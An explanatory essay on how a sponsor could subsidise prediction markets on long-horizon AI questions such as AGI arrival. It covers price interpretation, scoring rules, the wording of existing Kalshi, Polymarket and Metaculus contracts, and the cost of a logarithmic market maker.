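# Subsidising prediction markets on AI questions that resolve late or never

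## How a prediction market works and why one would subsidise it

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price, between 0 and 100 cents, can serve as a forecast. New York had organised markets on presidential races from the 1880s to the 1940s, and the University of Iowa opened a small academic one for the 1988 election. The two largest exchanges today are Kalshi, which holds a licence from a US federal regulator, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain.

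Suppose a foundation has $10,000 to spend on a forecast of whether an AI milestone will be reached within ten years. The foundation is the sponsor, and the subsidy is the money it expects to lose to traders in return for a better forecast. Election markets do without a subsidy, so the need for one here takes some explaining.

### Yes shares, No shares and the price

Ada thinks the milestone is likely and offers 60 cents for a Yes share, which pays $1 if the milestone is reached in time. Ben doubts it and offers 40 cents for a No share, which pays $1 otherwise. The exchange matches their offers and holds the combined dollar as collateral until resolution, the decision under the contract's written rules on which side wins. The winner collects the dollar, for a profit of 40 cents if it is Ada or 60 cents if it is Ben. Polymarket's *How are prices calculated* uses the same two prices to show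 how a new market gets its first trade.

The Yes and No prices sum to $1 because every pair of shares is backed by exactly $1. Polymarket lets any user exchange $1 for one Yes share and one No share, or exchange such a pair for $1. If Yes cost 55 cents and No cost 40, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and exchange them for $1, a sure profit of 5 cents. If they cost 65 and 40 cents, anyone could exchange $1 for a pair and sell the two shares for $1.05. These trades push the total back towards $1, give or take fees.

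The price of a share reflects traders' probability estimates because they value it by its expected payout. Someone who thinks the milestone has a 70% chance expects a Yes share to pay 70 cents on average, so she buys at 60 cents (leaving aside the wait). Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects a No share to pay 50 cents on average, so he buys it at 40 cents. Yes buyers push the Yes price up, No buyers push it down, and it settles where the two sides balance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared prices on 46,282 Kalshi contracts with the outcomes. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices grew more accurate as closing approached.

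### Whose probability is it?

The price at which the two sides balance need not equal the traders' average opinion. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that each trader stakes a whole budget on whichever side the trader thinks is underpriced. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three Yes shares but only one and a half No shares. The numbers of Yes and No shares must match, so twice as much money has to be on the No side. One can therefore infer from the price only that a third of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 33%, not how far above or below 33% the traders' estimates are.

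Manski calculated that this lets the mean belief lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p² when the price is p. At 50 cents the range is 25% to 75%. The mean is close to 25% if traders with half the money are sure the event won't occur and the rest think it barely more likely than not. At 10 cents the range is 1% to 19%.

Staking everything on a small edge is reckless, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more careful traders. These traders have logarithmic utility, meaning each extra dollar matters less the richer they are, so they stake only part of their wealth. At price p, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) Yes shares, or No shares if the number is negative. The price then equals the mean belief if wealth and belief are unrelated, and the wealth-weighted mean belief if they are related.

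Suppose a market has two traders. Ada has $100 and thinks the chance of Yes is 70%, while Ben has $900 and thinks it is 20%. The simple average of their estimates is 45%, but the market clears at 25 cents, with Ada buying 240 Yes shares for $60 and Ben buying the 240 matching No shares for $180. The price is much closer to Ben's estimate because he has nine times as much money.

For other degrees of caution, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that price and mean belief usually lie within a percentage point of each other when beliefs span about ten points. The gap widens as beliefs spread out, and it can be large when opinion splits into two camps. Informed people hold very different views on AI milestones, so the gap may be large there, and the price is at best a wealth-weighted average of beliefs.

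Weighting by money may still work well if the money belongs to people who judge well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied Kalshi's 2024 election markets, where 86% of traders were male and half were under 30. Prices did not follow the traders' politics, because people with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. But an election market soon takes money from people who judge badly, while a single ten-year question does not do so until it resolves.

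Other factors also affect the price. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), discussing Kalshi's contracts on economic data, lists risk premia, fees, thin trading and stale quotes among them. Very low prices deserve particular suspicion. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated a loss of 19.3 cents per dollar on such purchases, but a gain of 4.1 cents once they grouped related contracts by event and counted each event equally. A price of 5 cents on an AI event is therefore little more than a rough indication that the event is unlikely.

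### Order books and automated market makers

Ada and Ben traded through an order book, the list of standing offers on an exchange. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* calls the person who posts an offer the maker and the person who accepts it the taker; the exchange never takes a side in the trade.

Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a real contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the figure came out, the best offers were 32 cents for Yes and 72 cents for No. These add up to $1.04 without breaking the $1 rule, because somebody was bidding 28 cents for Yes, and taking the other side of that bid means buying No at 72. The 4 cents between 28 and 32 are the spread, the price of trading immediately. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, and a larger buyer had to pay 33 cents for the rest. Liquidity is how much one can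 buy or sell before the price moves noticeably.

The price a prediction market displays may not be one at which anyone can trade. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so with a bid of 34 cents and an offer of 40 cents, it shows 37. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, it shows the last traded price instead, which may be old if the question is rarely traded.

An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy and sell, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. A formula sets its prices, which move after each trade. The program tends to lose money to traders who know more than its current price reflects, and a sponsor covers that loss. The best-known design, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), caps the loss in advance.

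### Paying for an honest number

The sponsor could also skip the trading and pay a forecaster directly for a probability, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the sponsor pays her, in dollars, whatever probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes the probability is 70% and reports 70%, she expects 0.7 × $0.70 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.58. If she reports 100%, she expects $0.70.

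A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. The quadratic score is the simplest: pay $1 minus the square of the distance between the report and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. For the same forecaster, who believes 70%:

| Report | Paid if Yes | Paid if No | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
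| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r, her expected payment in dollars is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = q. Reporting a number 20 percentage points away from her belief costs her 4 cents on average, while being 2 points away costs her 0.04 cents, so the rule gives her only a weak reason to be exact.

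Researchers use the same squared distance, called the Brier score, to compare forecasters after the fact. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the 2024 US presidential race, Crane and Strumpf gave the markets without betting caps scores between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scores between 0.241 and 0.252. On a single event, the best score goes to whoever gave the eventual winner the highest probability, so I would put more weight on the other contests they scored.

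Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the seven battleground states and in nineteen Senate races. But thinly traded markets can be less accurate than a decent statistical forecast. Kalshi's contracts on twenty-four House districts, which together drew under $250,000, scored 0.241 against 0.192 for the FiveThirtyEight model (lower is better).

### Why informed traders need somebody to lose to

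With a scoring rule, someone always pays the forecaster. Nobody pays Ada and Ben to trade with each other, so whatever one wins the other loses, and fees leave them with less in total. If both are well informed and both know this, they have a reason not to trade at all.

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) showed why with a small example. An event will have outcome A or B, and a hidden clue numbered 1 to 5 is evidence about which. The chance of A is 80%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 20% for clues 1 to 5 respectively. The clue is 3, but Ada learns only that it is 3 or 4, and works out a two-thirds chance of A. Ben learns only that it is 2 or 3, and works out a two-thirds chance of B. They consider an even bet of a dollar, Ada on A and Ben on B, and each expects to gain 33 cents.

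Then each considers what the other's willingness to bet reveals. Ben would recognise clue 1 exactly and refuse the bet, since A is 80% likely there. So if Ada had learnt "1 or 2", Ben's acceptance would have told her that the clue was 2, where A has only a 25% chance, and she would have refused. Ben can follow this reasoning, so if Ada accepts, he knows the clue is not 2 and must be 3, where the odds are even. Ada reaches the same conclusion by starting from clue 5. Neither now expects any profit, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would refuse the bet.

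Milgrom and Stokey proved that new private information alone gives traders no reason to trade if they agree on how to interpret evidence, they have already made the trades their tastes and earlier opinions called for, and their rationality is common knowledge. Different opinions about AI can still produce bets when a market opens. But under these conditions, a person who then spends three months studying the question earns nothing, because offering to trade reveals what they found. Real traders are less rational and do trade, but the argument still explains why a market of experts tends to have little trading, and why few people would put much time or money into research for it.

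A prediction market needs traders who are willing to lose money, and on the big exchanges these are mostly people who bet for fun or on a hunch. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram reports that about 3% of 1.7 million accounts earn steady profits and are mostly responsible for making prices accurate, and that their profits come from the losses of the majority. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi users with a single election trade had the lowest returns of any group, and those with more than 5,000 trades had the highest. Much of that gap came from Harris's defeat, because the single-trade users had put 73% of their money on her.

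Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found the same flow of money in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. One market asked whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, the fraternity brothers bought No, and the Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers lose on trades like these, but they stay in the market because other takers overpay for Yes so reliably that makers still earn 1.91 cents per contract on questions about a single person or company.

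Hedgers can play the same part. A firm that would suffer if the milestone arrived might buy Yes shares at a slightly bad price, as it buys insurance. In Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), Whitaker and Mazlish argue that ordinary finance already serves most such demand. They also argue that gamblers want quick results: in March 2024 bettors had staked £5,190 on that summer's Wimbledon winner, and £227,421 on a minor tennis match in progress. The exchanges have since boomed, as Hanania points out in *Prediction markets need prestige*, but mostly not in technology. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, sports, politics and crypto account for about 90% of the money spent on Polymarket, and technology for 1.1%.

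Commenters in *Question for prediction market people*, a LessWrong forum discussion, say a sponsor can subsidise a market by running a bot that deliberately trades at poor prices or by offering a cash prize to the best trader. One of them, from the play-money site Manifold, warns that subsidies there raised activity only when they made a market one of the best opportunities on offer. The foundation's $10,000 therefore has to be enough to attract good forecasters who could spend their time elsewhere.

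### What ten years does to the bargain

A dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar that arrives later. The discount factor, D = exp(−rT), is the number of dollars that grows to $1 in T years at a yearly interest rate r, compounded continuously. At 4% over ten years, D is about 0.67, so a promise to pay traders $10,000 at the end of the foundation's question is worth about $6,700 to them at the start.

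Late payment also keeps away people who could correct the price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who thinks an event is 60% likely when a share costs 50 cents. She expects to make 10 cents per share whether the payout comes tomorrow or in five years. If it comes in five years, she could earn nearly 11 cents with hardly any risk by putting the 50 cents in a bond at 4%, so she buys the bond and leaves the price uncorrected.

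Judging whether an AI system has reached a milestone is harder than judging who won an election, which ends in an official count. Two people can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Traders then have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the technology, and the price combines both forecasts.

Payment may also never arrive, or arrive when it is worth nothing to the winner. The exchange could close before the ten years are up. If the foundation asked about a catastrophe that kills most people, a trader who was certain of it would still have no reason to buy Yes, because she would not expect to live to spend the dollar.

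## Writing the question, and how existing AI contracts are worded and traded

The foundation first has to choose what its contract will pay on. Most existing contracts about advanced AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, pointed to recent research papers that contradict this claim and propose new ways to measure AGI.

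A contract needs a rule that a stranger can apply, so its author has to replace "AGI" with something easier to check. The usual substitutes are a company's announcement, a benchmark score, a judge's verdict or a list of tests.

### A company's announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket both resolve AI contracts on announcements, which are easy to check. Kalshi's OpenAI contract dates from January 2024. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register from the US derivatives regulator, lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's page for trading the contract from a crypto wallet, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, omits "claim" from its title. The rule there still pays Yes "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome.

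Polymarket's version pays Yes holders if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by the end of 2026. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, the main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts.

Kalshi's "any company" series has a stricter wording requirement. Under the rule in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. Kalshi checks the outcome against company statements, regulatory filings and nineteen news organisations.

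The price of such a contract is a forecast of what a company will say. It depends on the technology only through this sum:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose Ada thinks OpenAI has a 40% chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 50% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 10% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. She puts the chance of an announcement at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. Ben thinks OpenAI has only a 10% chance of building AGI, an 80% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 20% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. He gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% as well. Neither has a reason to trade at 26 cents, even though they disagree by a factor of four about the chance of AGI, which is what the foundation cares about.

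Companies also have reasons to announce AGI early or to stay quiet. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public at a possible value of $850 billion when it made its boldest claims. When Huang declared AGI again in September, Fortune (2026) counted it as his third such claim and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. A company might instead keep a powerful system to itself, or avoid the term "AGI" because of its legal consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gives the term some legal weight, so one market on the play-money site Manifold has an option for an announcement "in the manner legally relevant" to that agreement.

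OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 was a real test of these wordings. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company called the release the beginning of the "AGI era". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. News reports also disagreed about OpenAI's position. Kagi News reported that OpenAI had said its model crossed the AGI threshold, while Newsradio WOOD's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

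Polymarket's wording allows a decent argument either way on whether OpenAI announced AGI. The argument for Yes is that a company president is an official representative and some outlets reported a claim. The argument for No is that Brockman gave a personal opinion and the press did not agree on what it meant. ClearMarket, which rates how clearly contracts define their outcomes, had already marked this one down in June for having several sources and no tie-break (*Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*). The "any company" rule gives a firmer No, because an "AGI era" is not an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI and Huang was talking about another company's model.

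Announcement contracts have another drawback for a sponsor paying for information. A few executives decide whether to make the announcement, and Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. The Information reported in late 2025 that AI companies were also trying to stop employees from betting on company secrets. There are good reasons for both restrictions, but they leave outsiders to set the price by guessing at a decision made inside a company.

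### A benchmark score

A contract that resolves on a benchmark does not depend on the company's announcements. One Kalshi contract pays according to which organisation has the top model on the LMSys leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Another pays if a model reaches a given leaderboard rating, and the exchange can list versions for any model, only non-proprietary models, or models from a particular country.

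These contracts are precise, but about something narrow. A high place on the leaderboard means that people prefer a chatbot's answers to its rivals'. A model earns points by beating the other models on the list, so a rating of 1,600 in ten years may mean something quite different from 1,600 today. Kalshi's terms exclude revisions made after the contract expires, so if the leaderboard's operators correct a mistake a day later, traders keep the payout that the mistake produced.

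Even a percentage score can depend on how the tester runs the test. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an AI agent explores an unfamiliar environment and works out the goal. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A contract on "a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore need to specify the software, or its holders would be betting on which run the judge accepts.

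Benchmarks also become too easy as AI systems improve. On Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts without staking money, 755 forecasters expected the best score on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, to reach 96.5% before 2027. A benchmark is a reasonable basis for a one-year contract, but the foundation's ten-year question would need a test, chosen now, that still separates weak systems from strong ones in the 2030s.

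A composite score may last longer. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a definition from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who average scores across ten equally weighted categories of ability. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%. To pass 95%, a system with full marks in nine categories would still need more than 50% in the tenth. If the threshold were 90%, that system could score zero in the tenth and only just miss it. But somebody still has to do the scoring, and the Manifold market resolves on what that score is "eventually judged" to be.

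### A judge's verdict

The foundation could instead name a judge and pay out according to that person's opinion. A sensible judge can handle cases that the rule's author did not foresee, such as a system trained to pass one test and useless for anything else. The price is then a forecast of the judge's opinion.

Manifold has several markets of this kind. One, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, pays according to whether its creator will "feel comfortable" using the word AGI for whatever system settles the Metaculus question. The price was 76%, but with only seven traders it is weak evidence.

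Judges can also disappear. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and the remaining traders had to discuss whether to copy the outcome of another market based on a Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation). People who had bet on one person's idea of AGI might then have been paid according to someone else's. Over ten years, this is a serious risk with any individual judge. A sponsor can reduce it by paying a panel of three or more, naming their replacements in advance, and writing down what evidence they may consider.

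Announcement contracts also need a judge when the announcement is unclear. Polymarket settles its OpenAI contract through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, where someone proposes an answer, which stands if nobody disputes it. If someone does, holders of UMA's token vote. Traders are therefore partly forecasting how token holders would read a phrase like "I do think we're there".

### A list of tests

Metaculus's two AGI questions ask for the date on which one system can meet a whole list of requirements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stronger question and gives its criteria in full. A single system must:

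- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it
- control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large question-and-answer benchmark
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try

The system also has to be one integrated whole, able for instance to explain its answers and report on its progress with the car.

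Requiring an AI to pass a list of tasks guards against a system that is good at only one thing, but the question can't resolve yes until the AI passes the last task. An AI that could do every office job would not count until someone gave it robot hands and had it assemble a model kit. The Turing test has a similar problem, because a commercial chatbot would reveal itself by refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Someone would have to want to run the test and build a version that pretends to be human. The list can also be too lenient, because every task takes hours at most, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to run a six-month project.

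The chance of meeting the whole list also depends on how correlated the items are. Suppose each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by some date. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the same advance leads to passes on all four, the chance is 80%. The foundation can't learn from a forecast for the whole list which test is causing a delay, so it may do better to buy a forecast for each test.

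The stronger Metaculus question can also resolve without any demonstration, either on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the criteria or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

Wording changes these forecasts by years. In 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the weaker question was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the stronger question, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Each question had about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters.

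Forecasts for announcements and for tests also differ widely. In June 2026 traders on Kalshi's "any company" series put the chance that a company would announce AGI before 2031 at 73%, while Metaculus forecasters gave about even odds that a system would meet the stronger list by then. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, but it is also what one would expect if companies find it easier to announce AGI than to meet the list's requirements, such as a robot that can follow the instructions in a model kit.

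The test a question depends on can also be discontinued. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) concerned an established Turing test contest. The contest lapsed, and the question resolved as "Ambiguous". Its five forecasters lost no money. With real money at stake, the rules would have to state in advance whether traders get a refund or the organiser picks a substitute test.

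### From deadlines to a distribution over dates

Most exchanges sell contracts on fixed deadlines, so a single price gives the chance that something happens by one date. Several deadlines on the same event, often called a ladder, give a rough distribution over dates. One subtracts each price from the next. Solflare's page for the OpenAI contract showed prices of 15, 26 and 44 cents in April 2026:

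| Period | Price of the contract ending then | Chance of an announcement in the period | Chance if there was none earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 15¢ | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 26¢ | 11% | 13% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 44¢ | 18% | 24% |
| 2030 or later, or never | none | 56% | |

The last column divides the chance of an announcement in each period by the chance that none came earlier. The result is 11/85, or about 13%, for 2027, and 18/74, or about 24%, for 2028 and 2029 together. A steady chance of about 13% a year would also give 24% over two years. So these traders priced the announcement roughly as if OpenAI had a steady one-in-eight chance of making it each year after 2026, and a higher rate in the first nine months.

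The ladder has no prices for individual dates after its last deadline. The 56% covers an announcement in 2031, an announcement in 2080 and AGI that nobody ever announces. If the rate of 13% a year continued, the median date would fall in late 2030, but that is an assumption no trader has bet on.

Subtracting one price from the next also magnifies small errors. In March 2026 the "any company" series stood at 56, 57 and 62 cents for deadlines at the start of 2029, 2030 and 2031, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). These prices imply a 1% chance of a first announcement during 2029 and 5% during 2030. By June the prices were 64, 71 and 73 cents, which imply 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030. It is hard to think of news that would make 2029 seven times as likely and 2030 less than half as likely. A few cents of noise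 in each price would explain the change, and so could the cost of waiting for a distant payout, which affects the later contracts more. The foundation can use a ladder for the general shape of the distribution, but it should not read much into any single step.

### How much money is behind the prices

Struct's figures from mid-June 2026 show how small the Polymarket AGI contract is beside shorter contracts on the same exchange:

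| Polymarket contract | Total volume |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | $1,820,000 |
| Alibaba has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | $634,000 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by 15 June 2026 | $225,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | $78,000 |
| A model outside the listed ones is best on 13 June 2026 | $59,300 |

The contract on a single month's best model had drawn more than twenty times as much trading as the AGI contract. A long-shot contract on who would lead on one particular Saturday had drawn nearly as much as the AGI contract. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model release in late 2025 had reached nearly $10 million. These contracts settle within days or weeks, and the exchanges' customers like quick results.

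The AGI contract had 504 traders and 3,371 transactions averaging about $23. The identically worded contract for 2025 finished with $358,000 of volume and 1,000 traders, according to Struct, and its last Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent. Halfway through 2026, the new contract had less than a quarter of the 2025 contract's volume.

Volume overstates the money at stake, because a share that changes hands five times counts five times. Open interest, the value of the contracts that people still hold, is a better measure, and it fell over the latest trades on Struct's page. There were eleven in about six days, and the largest was for 118 shares. In five of them, a Yes holder and a No holder both sold, so Polymarket cashed in the matching pairs and $186 of collateral left the market. In the other six, existing shares passed from one holder to another.

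Struct put the contract's liquidity, a measure of the money behind standing offers, at $9,139. The foundation's $10,000 could more than double what traders can buy and sell in this contract, though it would be a small sum for an election market.

Spreads on long-dated contracts can be wide even where there is more trading. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 of volume and a final date at the end of 2027. For its most popular band, $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, which total $1.056 and imply a spread of 5.6 cents. The $2 to $2.25 trillion band had a displayed price of 7 cents and a spread of 7.9 cents. With spreads this wide, a displayed price is accurate to within a few cents at best.

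### Two checks on the prices

A reader can check a contract's price against other prices without knowing anything about AI. Near-identical contracts should cost about the same, and a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than an otherwise identical one with an earlier deadline.

In late 2025 the contracts on an OpenAI announcement during 2026 passed the first check, with prices on Kalshi and Polymarket between 11% and 15%. By mid-June 2026 they failed it, with prices of about 5% on Kalshi and about 13% on Polymarket.

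A trader could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for 87. That costs 92 cents and pays $1 at the end of the year if both exchanges decide the same way, a return of almost 9% in under seven months. Both shares are worthless if an announcement counts on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Let *a* be the chance of that, and *b* the chance of the opposite case, in which both shares pay. The expected payout is 1 − *a* + *b* dollars, so the trade breaks even when *a* − *b* is 8 percentage points.

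Polymarket's rule is looser because it allows press reports to count, and events in September showed that an ambiguous statement was possible. The difference in wording could therefore explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same difference had produced no such gap six months earlier. Thin trading is a more likely cause of the rest. Someone who bought 1,000 of each share, if that many were on offer, would have risked $920 to make $80 before fees.

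Forecasts can also seem to disagree because they report different statistics. The Manifold copy of Metaculus's stronger question showed an expected date of 2036, against Metaculus's median of 2030. An expected date is an average, so a small chance of a very late date can move it well past the median. A forecast that gives 90% to 2030 and 10% to 2090 has a median of 2030 and an average of 2036.

The prices on Kalshi's "any company" series on 28 March 2026 fail the second check. PredictMarketCap listed "before April 2028" at 51% and "before July 2028" at 48%. Any announcement that comes before April also comes before July, so the second price shouldn't be lower.

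In principle this is a riskless profit. A trader who buys Yes on July for 48 cents and No on April for 49 spends 97 cents and gets back at least $1 whatever happens. If the announcement comes before April, the July share pays $1. If it comes after June or not at all, the April share pays $1. If it comes in between, both pay.

In practice, few people would make this trade. A spread of 4 cents on each contract would raise the cost from 97 cents to $1.01 and eliminate the profit. Even without a spread, the certain gain is 3 cents on 97 cents over two years, or about 1.5% a year, while a bond might pay 4%.

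## Setting up an automated market maker and working out its cost

Long-dated AI contracts have wide spreads because few people post offers on them. The foundation can fund an automated market maker to supply the missing offers. The usual choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a design with capped losses that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s.

### How the LMSR sets its prices

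The program counts the shares it has sold. Let q_Y be the number of Yes shares that traders hold, and q_N the number of No shares. From these it works out a running total, called the cost function:

C = b ln(exp(q_Y/b) + exp(q_N/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C, and a trader who sells receives the amount by which the sale lowers it. The price of the next tiny fraction of a Yes share is

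p = exp(q_Y/b) / (exp(q_Y/b) + exp(q_N/b))

The No price has q_N in the numerator instead, so the two prices always add up to $1. Before anyone trades, each price is 50 cents. The larger b is, the more shares it takes to move the price. If a question has more than two possible answers, C has one term for each.

The program's loss has a limit. Suppose the milestone is reached and Yes wins. The program owes traders q_Y dollars and has collected C − b ln 2, where b ln 2 is the starting value of C. C is never less than q_Y, because the first term alone would make it equal to q_Y. So the program has collected at least q_Y − b ln 2 and can't lose more than b ln 2. With n answers that start at equal prices, the limit is b ln n. To limit the loss on a Yes/No question to $10,000, the foundation needs b = 10,000/ln 2, or about 14,427.

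Ben then arrives, thinking the milestone has a 20% chance. A No share costs 50 cents and is worth 80 cents to him, so he buys until the No price reaches 80 cents. At that point exp(q_N/b) = 4, so he has bought b ln 4 = 20,000 shares. C has risen from b ln 2 ($10,000) to b ln 5 ($23,219), and Ben has paid the difference, $13,219, or about 66 cents a share. He expects a payout of 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000, a profit of about $2,781 before accounting for the wait. If the payout took ten years and he could earn 4% interest elsewhere, he would expect to end up with less money than if he hadn't bought the shares.

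### A scoring rule in sequence

If No wins, Ben's profit is $20,000 − $13,219 = $6,781, which equals b ln(0.8/0.5). If Yes wins, his profit is −$13,219, which equals b ln(0.2/0.5). On every trade, the trader's profit is b ln(new price/old price), using the prices of the outcome that occurs.

The logarithm of the probability one gave to the actual outcome is a proper scoring rule, like the quadratic score. Ben therefore expects the most profit if he moves the price exactly to his belief and stops. If he believes q and the price is p, his expected profit is b times

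q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief is from a price. For Ben it is 0.193, and 0.193 × 14,427 gives the $2,781 again.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes the mechanism as a scoring rule in which anyone can replace the current forecast and collect the score for the new one, as long as they pay the previous forecaster's score. *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes the payment as the change that an expert's prediction makes to the public forecast's score. This change may be negative.

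Suppose Ada trades after Ben and moves the price from 20% to 40%. The foundation then owes the following, if nobody else trades:

| | If No wins | If Yes wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (50% to 20%) | +$6,781 | −$13,219 |
| Ada (20% to 40%) | −$4,150 | +$10,000 |
| Foundation | −$2,630 | +$3,219 |

Ada's loss in the No column pays for part of Ben's gain. The foundation's profit or loss depends only on the starting and ending prices, however many people traded in between. The foundation makes money in the Yes column because the traders together moved the price away from the truth.

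The LMSR also removes Milgrom and Stokey's reason for experts not to trade. Ada and Ben refused to bet with each other because each could infer something from the other's willingness. The program trades with everybody at the formula's price, so its willingness reveals nothing. A single expert can therefore profit without finding an opponent, which makes the design suitable for obscure questions. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market scoring rule as working like an ordinary scoring rule when there are few traders and like a market maker when there are many.

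A trader who trades only once does best by moving the price to their true belief, but one who can trade again may do better by misleading others first. Suppose Ben, still believing 20%, buys Yes and moves the price from 50% to 60%, at an expected loss of $2,049. If Ada takes his purchase as evidence for Yes and moves the price to 80%, he can then move it down to 20% for an expected profit of $12,000. His total expected profit is $9,951, compared with $2,781 for moving the price straight from 50% to 20%.

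The bluff fails if Ada ignores him or somebody else corrects the price before he does, so it is mainly a danger in markets with very few traders. Hanson responds that even if people are tempted to lie along the way, repeated payments should eventually lead them to an equilibrium in which they can all foresee each other's statements. But the foundation wants to use the price in year two as well as at the end.

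### Choosing the starting price

An LMSR market does not have to start at 50%. If the outcome that occurs started at price p, the most the sponsor can lose is b ln(1/p). Starting Yes at 10% with b still at 14,427 raises the maximum loss to b ln 10, or $33,219. To keep the maximum loss at $10,000, the foundation would have to cut b to 4,343.

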